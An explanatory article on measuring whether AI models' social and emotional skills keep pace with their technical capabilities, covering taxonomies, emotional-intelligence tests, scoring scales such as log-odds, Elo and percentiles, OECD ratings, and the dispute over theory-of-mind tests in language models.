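# Do the social and emotional skills of AI systems keep pace with their other capabilities, and how is the gap measured?

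## What is being compared: social skills and general capability

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text to produce new text. Over the past few years, their developers have made them far better at mathematics, programming and science questions. People also bring them quarrels, grief and salary negotiations, where a good answer depends on understanding other people. The question is whether the models have improved as fast at understanding people as they have at technical subjects.

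Whether the social skills of AI systems keep pace with their other capabilities depends on which social skill researchers test and how they test it. Models have outscored people on some written tests of emotional understanding and have been more persuasive than people in some experiments. They fall short in other tests that require them to take part in a live interaction.

### Social cognition

The broadest term in this field is social cognition, which means processing social information and responding appropriately to it. This definition follows the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sorts human cognition into ten faculties for comparing AI systems with people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that can match the full range of human cognitive ability.) Eight are building blocks such as memory,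 attention and reasoning. The other two, social cognition and problem solving, are composites of these. For example, someone calming a tense family dinner has to perceive, remember, plan and hold back remarks all at once.

Burnell and colleagues divide social cognition into three parts:

- **Social perception** is the reading of cues in a face, a voice or a posture. A woman says on the phone that she is fine, and her brother hears from her tone that she isn't.
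- **Theory of mind** is reasoning about what others believe, want, feel and intend. If a colleague missed the message that the meeting had moved upstairs, theory of mind is what leads you to look for him downstairs.
- **Social skills** are the abilities to follow social norms and act effectively with others. They include cooperation (two flatmates sharing the work of a dinner party), negotiation (a buyer and a seller settling the price of a used car), persuasion (talking a stubborn father into seeing a doctor) and deception (keeping a surprise party secret from its guest of honour).

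Persuasion and deception could both count as harmful capabilities, as the taxonomy acknowledges, so a higher social score is not always good news.

The taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, regardless of what goes on inside it. A model that correctly recognizes that a character in a story feels humiliated gets credit for theory of mind, whether or not anything in the model resembles empathy. Burnell and colleagues also separate abilities from propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, and they count how it communicates with people as a propensity. A model may be able to pick out the reply that would comfort a grieving person in a multiple-choice question and still answer an actual grieving person with a numbered list of tips, a failure that only a test of open conversation would catch.

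Social cognition has fewer good tests than mathematics, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests available. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the blog post that announced the taxonomy, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered outside researchers a $200,000 prize pool to build tests for the five abilities with the widest gaps, including social cognition.

### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions in oneself and others, is an older and narrower idea. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed it in 1990 and divided it into four branches in 1997. The branches run from the most basic, perceiving emotions, to the most complex, managing them. *The ability model of emotional intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) later refined them. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso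 and colleagues, 2025) presents a revision of the best-known test of the ability, which keeps all four branches but renames the second.

| Branch | What it involves | A question type from the MSCEIT 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotions | Recognising emotion in faces, postures and other signals | Watch a short video of a face and name the emotion |
| Connecting emotions (formerly "facilitating thought") | Relating emotions to sensations, images and tasks | Given a person's mood, choose the task they would do well |
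| Understanding emotions | Working out what emotions mean, how they mix and how they change | Say which emotions combine to make a more complex one |
| Managing emotions | Guiding feelings in oneself and others | Read a scene between people and choose the response that would produce a stated emotional result |

In popular use, "emotional intelligence" also refers more loosely to a set of traits such as optimism and motivation. Mayer and colleagues define it more strictly, as an ability that people show by solving problems with right and wrong answers. They reject self-ratings because people are poor judges of their own emotional intelligence.

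Both versions of the test rely on experts to decide the right answers. On the original, an answer's score was the share of experts who had chosen it, so an option that 81% of them picked was worth 0.81. For the revision, Mayer and colleagues gave eight psychologists manuals of the relevant research, had them discuss their disagreements, and dropped the questions that still had no clear answer. This makes the answer key more defensible, but it probably also favours questions that experts can agree on and that existing research already answers. A model trained on that research may do better on these questions than on other questions about emotion.

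Ability and behaviour can differ in people too. Mayer and colleagues argue that intelligence tests measure a person's potential better than their typical behaviour, and that someone can have an ability but not use it when it would help. This distinction is similar to the one between abilities and propensities in the DeepMind taxonomy.

Emotional intelligence and social cognition overlap only partly. Both include reading fear in a face and calming somebody down. Emotional intelligence also includes handling one's own feelings, which have no agreed counterpart in a language model. Social cognition also includes many skills that need not involve emotion, such as keeping track of who knows what.

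### How the two kinds of ability relate in people

Emotional and general intelligence are loosely related in people. Psychologists express such a relation as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that people's scores on two tests rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that a score on one test doesn't help predict the other. The idea of general intelligence itself came from correlations, which showed that people who do well on one kind of mental problem tend to do well on others.

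Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, pooled 87 studies with 24,627 participants to test whether abilities for reasoning about people (emotions, social situations, personality) form a separate group from abilities for reasoning about things (numbers, shapes, abstract patterns). The thing-centred abilities correlated with one another at 0.74. The people-centred abilities correlated with one another at 0.43, and with the thing-centred ones at only 0.29. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 55% among the thing-centred abilities and about 8% between the two groups. On these figures, a person's mathematics score only weakly predicts their score on a test about people.

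Mayer and colleagues give a higher estimate of the correlation between emotional intelligence and other broad kinds of intelligence, around 0.60 after adjusting for measurement error. Bryan and Mayer also corrected for measurement error, so that alone cannot explain the difference. The choice of test seems to matter a lot. In *QEPro*, a paper on an emotional intelligence test for French managers, the correlation with a test of abstract reasoning was 0.28. Earlier studies cited in the paper found 0.19 for the original MSCEIT and 0.60 for another test, the GECo, though not all of them used the same reasoning test. The sample also matters. Of the 87 studies that Bryan and Mayer pooled, 58 used mainly college students, who differ less in ability than the whole population does, and a narrow range tends to lower correlations. A fair reading is that the correlation is positive but well below 1,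 somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6.

The link between emotional intelligence and cognitive ability also depends on the branch of emotional intelligence. The literature review in *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence* describes mostly weak to modest links, with the strongest between understanding emotions and crystallized ability, which means acquired knowledge and verbal skill. One would expect a system trained on text to do well at understanding emotions.

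Even in people, social ability may not be a single ability. Bryan and Mayer found that tests of social intelligence correlated with tests of emotional intelligence at just 0.23, no more strongly than with tests about things. Unreliable tests may partly explain this. The social intelligence tests had an average reliability of 0.63, where 1 means no random error, and the lowest was 0.10.

These figures do not automatically apply to AI, because they describe how people differ from one another. Models differ for other reasons, including the computing power and data used to train them.

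### The vocabulary of testing

Researchers compare models by giving them a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To judge whether a score of 70% is good, they need a human baseline, which is the scores of a described group of people on the same test under the same conditions. The description matters because a model that outscores a sample of the general public may still score below trained counsellors. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

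As AI systems improve, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that benchmarks are also uninformative near zero, because at either end a wide range of capability produces almost the same score. Flat scores on a saturated social test are therefore not evidence that social progress has stopped.

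A short program can check the answer to a sum, but not whether a reply to a bereaved person was kind. Researchers therefore use human raters or, because people are slow and expensive, a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. The results then depend partly on the judge's own social understanding.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This training has greatly improved performance in mathematics and programming, where working through a problem in steps has an obvious benefit. The benefit is less obvious when a model has to infer what people think and feel.

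### The pace of general capability

AI systems have improved very quickly at technical work. One measure is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of unpublished, research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, or 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). QbitAI reported that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. For software work, a common measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Time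 Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered some recent values by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. To try to get around this, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), giving more weight to the most informative ones. The units are arbitrary and there is no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports a score of 167 for that model. The best score therefore rose by 17 points in a little over a year, nearly as much as the 20-point gap between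 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Do social skills keep pace?" can mean three things, and people often answer one of them with evidence about another.

Whether AI social skills keep pace with other capabilities can be a question about a level gap, a pace gap or a correlation. A level gap is the difference between a system and a human reference group on a skill at one date. For example, there is a level gap if today's best model negotiates worse deals than the average adult, regardless of how quickly models are improving. A pace gap is the difference between the rates at which two skills improve over successive models, so measuring it requires scores on both skills from models of different dates. A correlation would mean that models that do better than others at mathematics also tend to do better at social tasks.

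The same scores can support opposite conclusions about whether social skills are keeping up, depending on the measure used. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a mathematics test and 50, 52, 54 and 56 on a social test, and the average person scores 70 on both. The two sets of scores have a perfect correlation of 1, but mathematics scores rise by 20 points per model and social scores by only 2. The newest model is 10 points above the average person in mathematics and 14 below in social skill. If every social score were 30 points higher, all four models would beat the average person on the social test, but the correlation and the gap in pace would not change.

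In the example, a point on the social test is worth the same as a point on the mathematics test, but we can't assume that about real tests.

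## How a gap between two different skills is calculated

A percentage score is the share of a test's questions that a model answered correctly, so it depends on how hard the test writers made the questions. Gaining one point may require a trivial improvement on one test and a large one on another. The difference between a model's mathematics score and its social score therefore depends on the test writers as well as the model, and so does the difference in how many points each score has risen.

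### Three ways to measure the same progress

In an invented example, an older model scores 90% on a social test and 40% on a mathematics test, and its successor scores 98% and 70%. Which skill improved more?

Mathematics improved more in points, by 30 to 8, but the social skill improved more if you count the share of errors eliminated. The older model got 10 of every 100 social questions wrong and the newer one gets 2 wrong, so a fifth of the errors remain. In mathematics, the errors fell from 60 to 30 per 100 questions, so half remain.

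A third method uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 98% means 49 to 1. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds. For a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no maximum or minimum. They stretch the two ends of the percentage scale, so going from 98% to 99% raises the log-odds far more than going from 50% to 51%.

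| | Social test | Mathematics test | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90% → 98% | 40% → 70% | |
| Gain in points | 8 | 30 | Mathematics |
| Share of errors remaining | One fifth | One half | Social |
| Log-odds | 2.20 → 3.89 | −0.41 → 0.85 | |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.69 | 1.25 | Social |

Comparing gains in points assumes that an extra right answer is worth the same anywhere on the scale. That is reasonable if every right answer is useful by itself. But the older model had only 10 points left to gain on the social test, so no improvement there could have matched the 30-point gain in mathematics.

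Comparing errors assumes that what matters is the share of failures a new model eliminates. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, gives two contrasting examples. Nearly all the value of an autopilot may lie in removing the last fraction of a percent of errors, while even a low success rate at scientific breakthroughs would be transformative. A service that answers people in crisis is probably closer to the autopilot.

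Counting errors also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If the answer key is wrong on one question in every hundred, a perfect model would score 99%. A model that improves from 90% to 98% has then cut its own errors from 9 per hundred questions to 1, rather than from 10 to 2. This problem is probably worse in social tests, where the answer key often depends on experts agreeing with one another.

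The assumption behind log-odds is less obvious. It comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest model, the chance of a right answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Rearranging this gives the log-odds of a right answer as ability minus difficulty. Subtracting the older model's log-odds from the newer model's cancels out the difficulty and leaves only the gain in ability. This is exact for a single question and approximate for a whole test whose questions vary in difficulty. The subtraction seems to solve the problem of hard and easy tests.

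It does so only if both tests separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. On some tests a small improvement in ability raises the score a lot, and on others it barely moves it. Epoch AI allows for this in its Capabilities Index by giving each benchmark a slope, α:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve as in the simpler model, and the gain in capability is the gain in log-odds divided by the test's slope, α. In the example, the log-odds gain is 1.69 on the social test and 1.25 on the mathematics test, a ratio of about 1.35. If the social test's slope is more than 1.35 times the mathematics test's, mathematics improved more. The slopes of real benchmarks differ by at least that much. Lewis found that the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index released from 2024 onwards have slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of earlier ones, though he describes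 the analysis as ad hoc.

Correcting for guessing can also reverse the result. Suppose both tests are multiple choice with four options, so random answers score 25%. If you rescale the scores so that 25% counts as zero, the mathematics score rises from 20% to 60% and the social score from about 87% to 97%. The gain in log-odds is then slightly larger for mathematics (1.79) than for the social test (1.73).

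A comparison with people depends less on the choice of scale. Suppose people average 99% on the social test and 60% on the mathematics test. The newer model is then 1 point behind people on the social test and 10 points ahead in mathematics. In log-odds, it is 0.70 behind and 0.44 ahead. It makes twice as many social errors as people do and three quarters as many mathematical ones. Changing the scale changes the size of each gap, but as long as the scores stay in the same order, it doesn't change who is ahead on either test or the date at which models first match people.

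Chance can still change who is ahead. On a 200-question test, a score of 98% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about one point, as large as the social gap in the example.

### Capability has no natural unit

Lewis argues that no scale for AI capability has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat at any point on the thermometer, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than it was an hour ago. Measuring the speed of AI progress requires such a unit, and test scores don't provide one. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but we can't conclude that the first pupil is 50% better.

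A test score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to reflect the ability we care about. If both links are loose, we can still tell who is probably better, but to tell how much better, we need both to be almost exact. They are in sprinting, where someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. A footballer's running speed is also easy to measure, but it isn't a precise measure of how well they play. Lewis lists the performance of social workers and the happiness of marriages among the things that have no good scale, and tact and empathy seem to belong with them.

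The measures of general capability have the same weakness. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes its intervals from the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. A different curve would give different intervals, and Lewis cites a comparison in which a clipped straight line fitted the data about as well. He considers this a minor problem because the broad trend would look much the same. He worries more that designers keep writing new tests to distinguish between the latest models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of progress.

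METR's time horizons show how much the choice of scale matters. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability grew in proportion to minutes, the 426-minute rise was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. If each doubling counts as an equal step, the same rise was about 1.3 steps.

The argument has limits, some of which Lewis concedes. People can rank some gaps by size even without a unit, and some scales are more sensible than others. Temperature had no agreed scale until scientists had spent a long time refining their instruments and theories together. In the meantime, he recommends specific questions with concrete indicators. A related post, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, suggests tracking milestones and comparing samples of different models' work side by side.

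A comparison of social and technical progress should therefore calculate the gap on several scales and check whether they agree. Suppose the social score in the example had risen only from 90% to 91%. Mathematics would have improved more in points (30 against 1), in the share of errors removed (half against a tenth) and in log-odds (1.25 against 0.12). The result would reverse only if the slope of the mathematics test were more than ten times that of the social test. It would be hard to attribute such a large gap in pace to the choice of scale.

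### Elo ratings

Researchers can turn a judge's choices between pairs of replies into Elo ratings, a system that began in chess and now underlies, for example, the EQ-Bench rankings of emotional intelligence. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. A draw usually counts as half a win.

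Lewis points out that this is the same equation as the simple model of test questions, with an opponent in place of a question. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. If each test question counted as an opponent, the model in the example would have gained about 294 Elo points on the social test and 218 in mathematics.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If three models are rated 1000, 1200 and 1400, adding 500 to each rating changes none of the predictions. The models' results against one another would also be the same whether the average person belonged at 1100, below two of the models, or at 2000, far above all three. An Elo table without human entrants therefore cannot show a level gap, however many matches it includes.

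Adding people to the ratings would fix this. People would be rated 1500 if judges preferred their replies to the top model's 64% of the time, or about 1000 if judges preferred the top model's replies 91% of the time.

In February 2026, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform for testing AI models through games, would add Werewolf to test how models handle social dynamics. In Werewolf, players talk and vote to find the hidden enemies among them, who lie to survive. If only models play, the results can show which model deceives other models best, but not how well any of them would do playing with people.

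Elo ratings also make it hard to compare pace, because the gap between two models' ratings depends partly on the judge. Suppose one model gives the better answer in 91% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 400 points. If the judge picks at random in half the comparisons, that model wins only about 70% of them, and its measured lead shrinks to about 150 points. A judge of empathy may make many more mistakes than a program that checks sums, so the same real improvement could look much smaller in the social ratings.

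### DeepMind's protocol: a percentile among people

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing different skills by measuring each against the same group of people. Their protocol applies to all ten faculties in the DeepMind taxonomy and has three steps.

The first step is to test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. Researchers should keep the questions private ("held out"), because a model trained on the answers may repeat them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should isolate one faculty at a time, range from easy to hard for people, and come in several formats, because the format alone can raise or lower a score.

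The second is to give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, with the same instructions, response format and tools. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers, so the adults need internet access too.

In the third step, researchers combine the task results into one score per faculty, for each person and for the system. These scores could be simple averages or estimates from item response theory. The researchers then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to report the uncertainty, partly because the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

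Suppose the newer model in the invented example outperforms 20 of every 100 people on the social test and 65 of every 100 in mathematics. Both results are now expressed as a share of people outperformed, which is the same whether one counts points, errors or log-odds. This is the best available way to compare a model's level across different skills.

Using percentiles also assumes that differences among people are a good scale for measuring AI systems. On a test that almost everyone finds easy, one extra mistake can drop a system below most of the sample. Similar differences in percentile can also reflect very different changes in score. If scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), while moving from the 90th to the 99th takes more than one.

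A system's percentile also stops rising once it outperforms everyone in the sample. Hardly any adult could solve research-level mathematics problems like those in FrontierMath Tier 4, so a model that solves a few of them and a model that solves nearly all of them would have almost the same percentile. Percentiles would therefore miss much of the recent progress in mathematics and make a pace gap look smaller than it is.

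Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with profiles of three hypothetical systems. One falls below the human median on some faculties, another is above the median on all ten, and the third outperforms the best person in the sample on every faculty. Profiling a real system would first require better tests of social cognition.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of a real system by October 2026, but it has awarded prizes for designing new tests through a contest on Kaggle. One of the four grand prizes went to a test of whether models decline to answer when they are unsure, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games, won a prize for testing executive functions such as planning and self-control, and neither test measures social cognition.

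Turn Bench, a new test, falls far short of the full protocol. Only five people tried its games for the human comparison, and they found them trivial, according to *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* by zxsimon, one of the two designers. A sample that small can show that a game is easy for some people, but it cannot place a model at a percentile of the adult population. Zxsimon adds that a model's score depends on both its ability and how well the prompt draws that ability out. If researchers have had more practice at prompting models for mathematics than for social tasks, some of the measured gap may come from the prompts.

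### The OECD's five-level scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, rates AI using expert judgement instead of a single test. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine domains, each with a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 describes things AI systems have long been able to do, and level 5 describes a system that can replicate every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of the abilities described there. The OECD developed the scales with 30 experts, including AI researchers, psychologists and labour economists, and 25 other researchers reviewed them, according to its paper *From PISA to AI*.

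The OECD's published ratings describe the best AI systems of November 2024. They put language at level 3 and social interaction at level 2, the same level as problem solving, metacognition, the handling of objects and robotic intelligence. Social interaction was therefore one of five domains, out of nine, rated one level below language.

Nor do all the ratings describe the same kind of AI. The OECD gave each domain the level of its best systems, whatever their type. Its commentary also says how language models did on their own in six of the domains:

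| Domain | Best AI system of any kind | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 1 |

Language models were rated one level lower in problem solving than in social interaction. The level 2 rating for problem solving was based on older symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules and do very well at narrow tasks such as planning deliveries. The experts considered language models too unreliable for that rating because they made things up.

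The social rating also depended partly on having a body, since the level 2 description includes simple movements that express emotion. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, reached level 2 because of its strong social memory, although the OECD noted that it had no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO reached the same level with a body, basic perception and some identity, but much weaker problem solving. Systems with almost opposite strengths can therefore get the same score. The scale is also a poor guide to whether a chatbot gives good advice about a family quarrel, because the chatbot loses credit for being unable to move. Some of the relevant ability counts towards the language rating instead, where the level 3 description includes advanced social reasoning.

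The ratings are also less comparable across domains than they look. The OECD says all its ratings fell at 2 or 3 partly because it built the scales with past achievements at the lower levels and remaining challenges at the upper ones. A level 2 in two domains does not mean that AI is equally far from human ability in both. The experts also placed AI's tendency to make things up at different points on different scales. Fixing it belongs to level 5 in knowledge, while critical evaluation of one's own knowledge appears at level 3 in metacognition. Language models only just reached level 3 in language, so slightly stricter experts would have put language at level 2, the same as social interaction.

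These ratings predate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which the OECD left for the next edition. The OECD team planned to update the scales in early 2026. To show that some skills are improving faster than others, the OECD would have to rate newer systems on unchanged scales.

### Theory of mind in "A Definition of AGI"

Another approach combines scores for many abilities into one total, which requires deciding how much each ability counts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Its score has ten domains worth 10% each, and 100% means AGI.

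Social cognition is not one of the framework's ten domains. Theory of mind is part of the on-the-spot reasoning domain and is worth 2% of the total, so a system could fail every theory-of-mind question and still score 98%. Mathematics, by comparison, is a whole domain worth 10%. A few other items touch on social perception, such as recognising facial expressions and holding a spoken conversation without long delays, but there is no separate category for cooperation, negotiation or persuasion.

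Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a total score of 27% and GPT-5 a total of 57%. Theory of mind rose from 0 to the full 2 points, and mathematics from 4 to the full 10. Mathematics therefore added three times as much to the total, but theory of mind improved more as a share of the points available, from 0% to 100% compared with 40% to 100% for mathematics. Which skill seems to have advanced further depends on how the skills are weighted. Because GPT-5 already had full marks in both, the framework cannot show whether a gap has opened between them since.

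Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten domains equally. A system with no ability to retain new information could still earn most of the points for speed, and he doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent. The same objection applies to a system that cannot work out what other people know, which would lose even fewer points. Burnell and colleagues separately criticize existing efforts to measure AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The "well-educated adult" standard is a description, and a human baseline would require scores from actual adults.

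Better weights and a larger human sample would not show whether any test borrowed from psychology measures the same property in machines as in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question for adapted test items. In one sample question from Hendrycks and colleagues, a woman picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the test-taker must judge whether she is likely to know. A person who answers correctly has probably pictured what she can and cannot see. A language model may have done something equivalent, or it may have recognised the pattern from many similar puzzles in its training data.

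## Tests of reasoning about other people's minds

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a short story in which a character believes something untrue. Anyone who only reports the facts of the story gets the answer wrong, so a right answer seems to require keeping the character's beliefs separate from reality. Children begin to manage this at around age four. Researchers have given language models the same kind of story since 2023 and still disagree about what a right answer shows.

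### One false-belief story, step by step

In one such story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. When John comes home, where will he look for the cat?

John was away and didn't see Mark move the cat from the basket to the box, so he still believes it is in the basket and will look there. To reach this answer by tracking beliefs, you keep one record of where the cat is and a separate record of where each person thinks it is, and you update a person's record only when that person sees or hears of a change.

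A model could get the same answer without working out what the person believes. It could name whichever container the cat isn't in, or it could recognise the plot (someone leaves, an object moves, the person returns) and give the object's original place. Both shortcuts work on every story with this plot, and the large share of the internet used to train a model probably includes many of them.

*Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives two versions of a story in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B. In the first, Natalie leaves before the move and comes back afterwards, so she will look in box A. In the second, a control called a true-belief story, she never leaves the room, so she presumably saw the move and will look in box B. Someone who tracks beliefs changes their answer between the two versions, while someone who takes the shortcut of following the usual plot answers box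 A both times. A test without true-belief stories cannot distinguish between these methods. ChatGPT solved the first version, and *Brain in a Vat* uses the pair to illustrate how ChatGPT fails.

### The dispute over the first successes

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started the argument in early 2023, when he gave false-belief stories to a series of language models. GPT-3.5 solved 93% of them, about as many as a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the version he published in 2024 used 40 tasks, which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote by hand so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75%, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation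 in large language models* (2025) compares to the performance of six-year-olds. The two percentages come from different versions of the study, so they don't mean that GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed small details in two of Kosinski's stories, the one about the cat and one in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside the bag, so she should believe it holds chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%. Each change should have altered the correct answer, but GPT-3.5 mostly still gave the original one.

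| Ullman's change | What the character should now believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | It holds popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | She has no reason to expect chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | It holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | It holds popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The cat is where Mark put it | 94% |
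| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | The cat is where Mark put it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The cat is where Mark put it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is where Mark put it | 99% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the claim that GPT-3.5 was tracking beliefs. The scene is easy to picture, and Mark knows where he put the cat, but the model gave the answer that fits the usual plot. Its answers were also sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt, which should worry both sides. Ullman first reported a further failure on the transparent bag, then found that an accidental double space in his prompt had caused it. With a single space, GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would look forward to popcorn.

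*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios that the model failed. Ullman had already argued that a few failures can matter more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy answers, and nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

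Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. Eight well-chosen failures are good evidence that GPT-3.5 wasn't reliably tracking who had seen what. They can't be used to estimate how often it would fail on ordinary stories, because Ullman was looking for stories that would make it fail.

Kosinski also argued that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to rethink tests they have used on children for decades. Ullman rejects this choice, arguing that a test can be valid for people because we know roughly how people solve it, but that a machine that gives the same answers in a different way has not shown the same ability. This seems right, though it means that correct answers alone could never settle whether a model has theory of mind.

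Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) later investigated one of these failures in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by altering the transparent-container story one step at a time. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Missing this common-sense inference may not count as a failure to understand false beliefs, but it will still lead a model to misjudge what people know.

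Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with people on a much wider set of tests. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* reports that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that it also understood irony better than people did. Another broad comparison, *ToMBench* (2024), was less favourable to GPT-4, which averaged 75.3% across eight kinds of task, while people averaged 85.4%. GPT-4 still beat people on the false-belief stories, which *ToMBench* attributes to the stories' tendency to follow one pattern. False-belief stories, the most famous test of theory of mind, may therefore be among the least informative tests for a language model.

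### Conversations and nested beliefs

Newer tests make it harder to track who knows what. FANToM, published in 2023, uses conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say. Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena are planning a holiday. Lena leaves to take a phone call, the other two settle on Lisbon, and when she returns they are talking about the weather. The test-taker has to work out who could say where the group is going, and who has access to a given piece of information. Knowing the classic plot helps less here because no object moves between containers.

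People score 87.5% on FANToM. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 40.5% even when it reasoned step by step. They then tried splitting the work between the model and an ordinary program:

1. The model translates the text into a list of starting facts and a list of actions, such as "Tom tells Priya X".
2. The program carries out the actions in order, skips any that are impossible, and keeps a log of the situation after each one, including who has seen or heard what.
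3. The model reads the log and answers the question.

With this help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.3%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on such tests mainly because they parse text badly and lose track of events, and less because they reason badly about beliefs. The gain is impressive, but the conclusion depends on whether keeping track of events counts as part of reasoning about beliefs. In a conversation like the one about Lisbon, tracking beliefs mostly means keeping a log of who heard what. A person who kept forgetting that Lena had been out of the room would seem to have a social problem, even if the cause was losing track of events.

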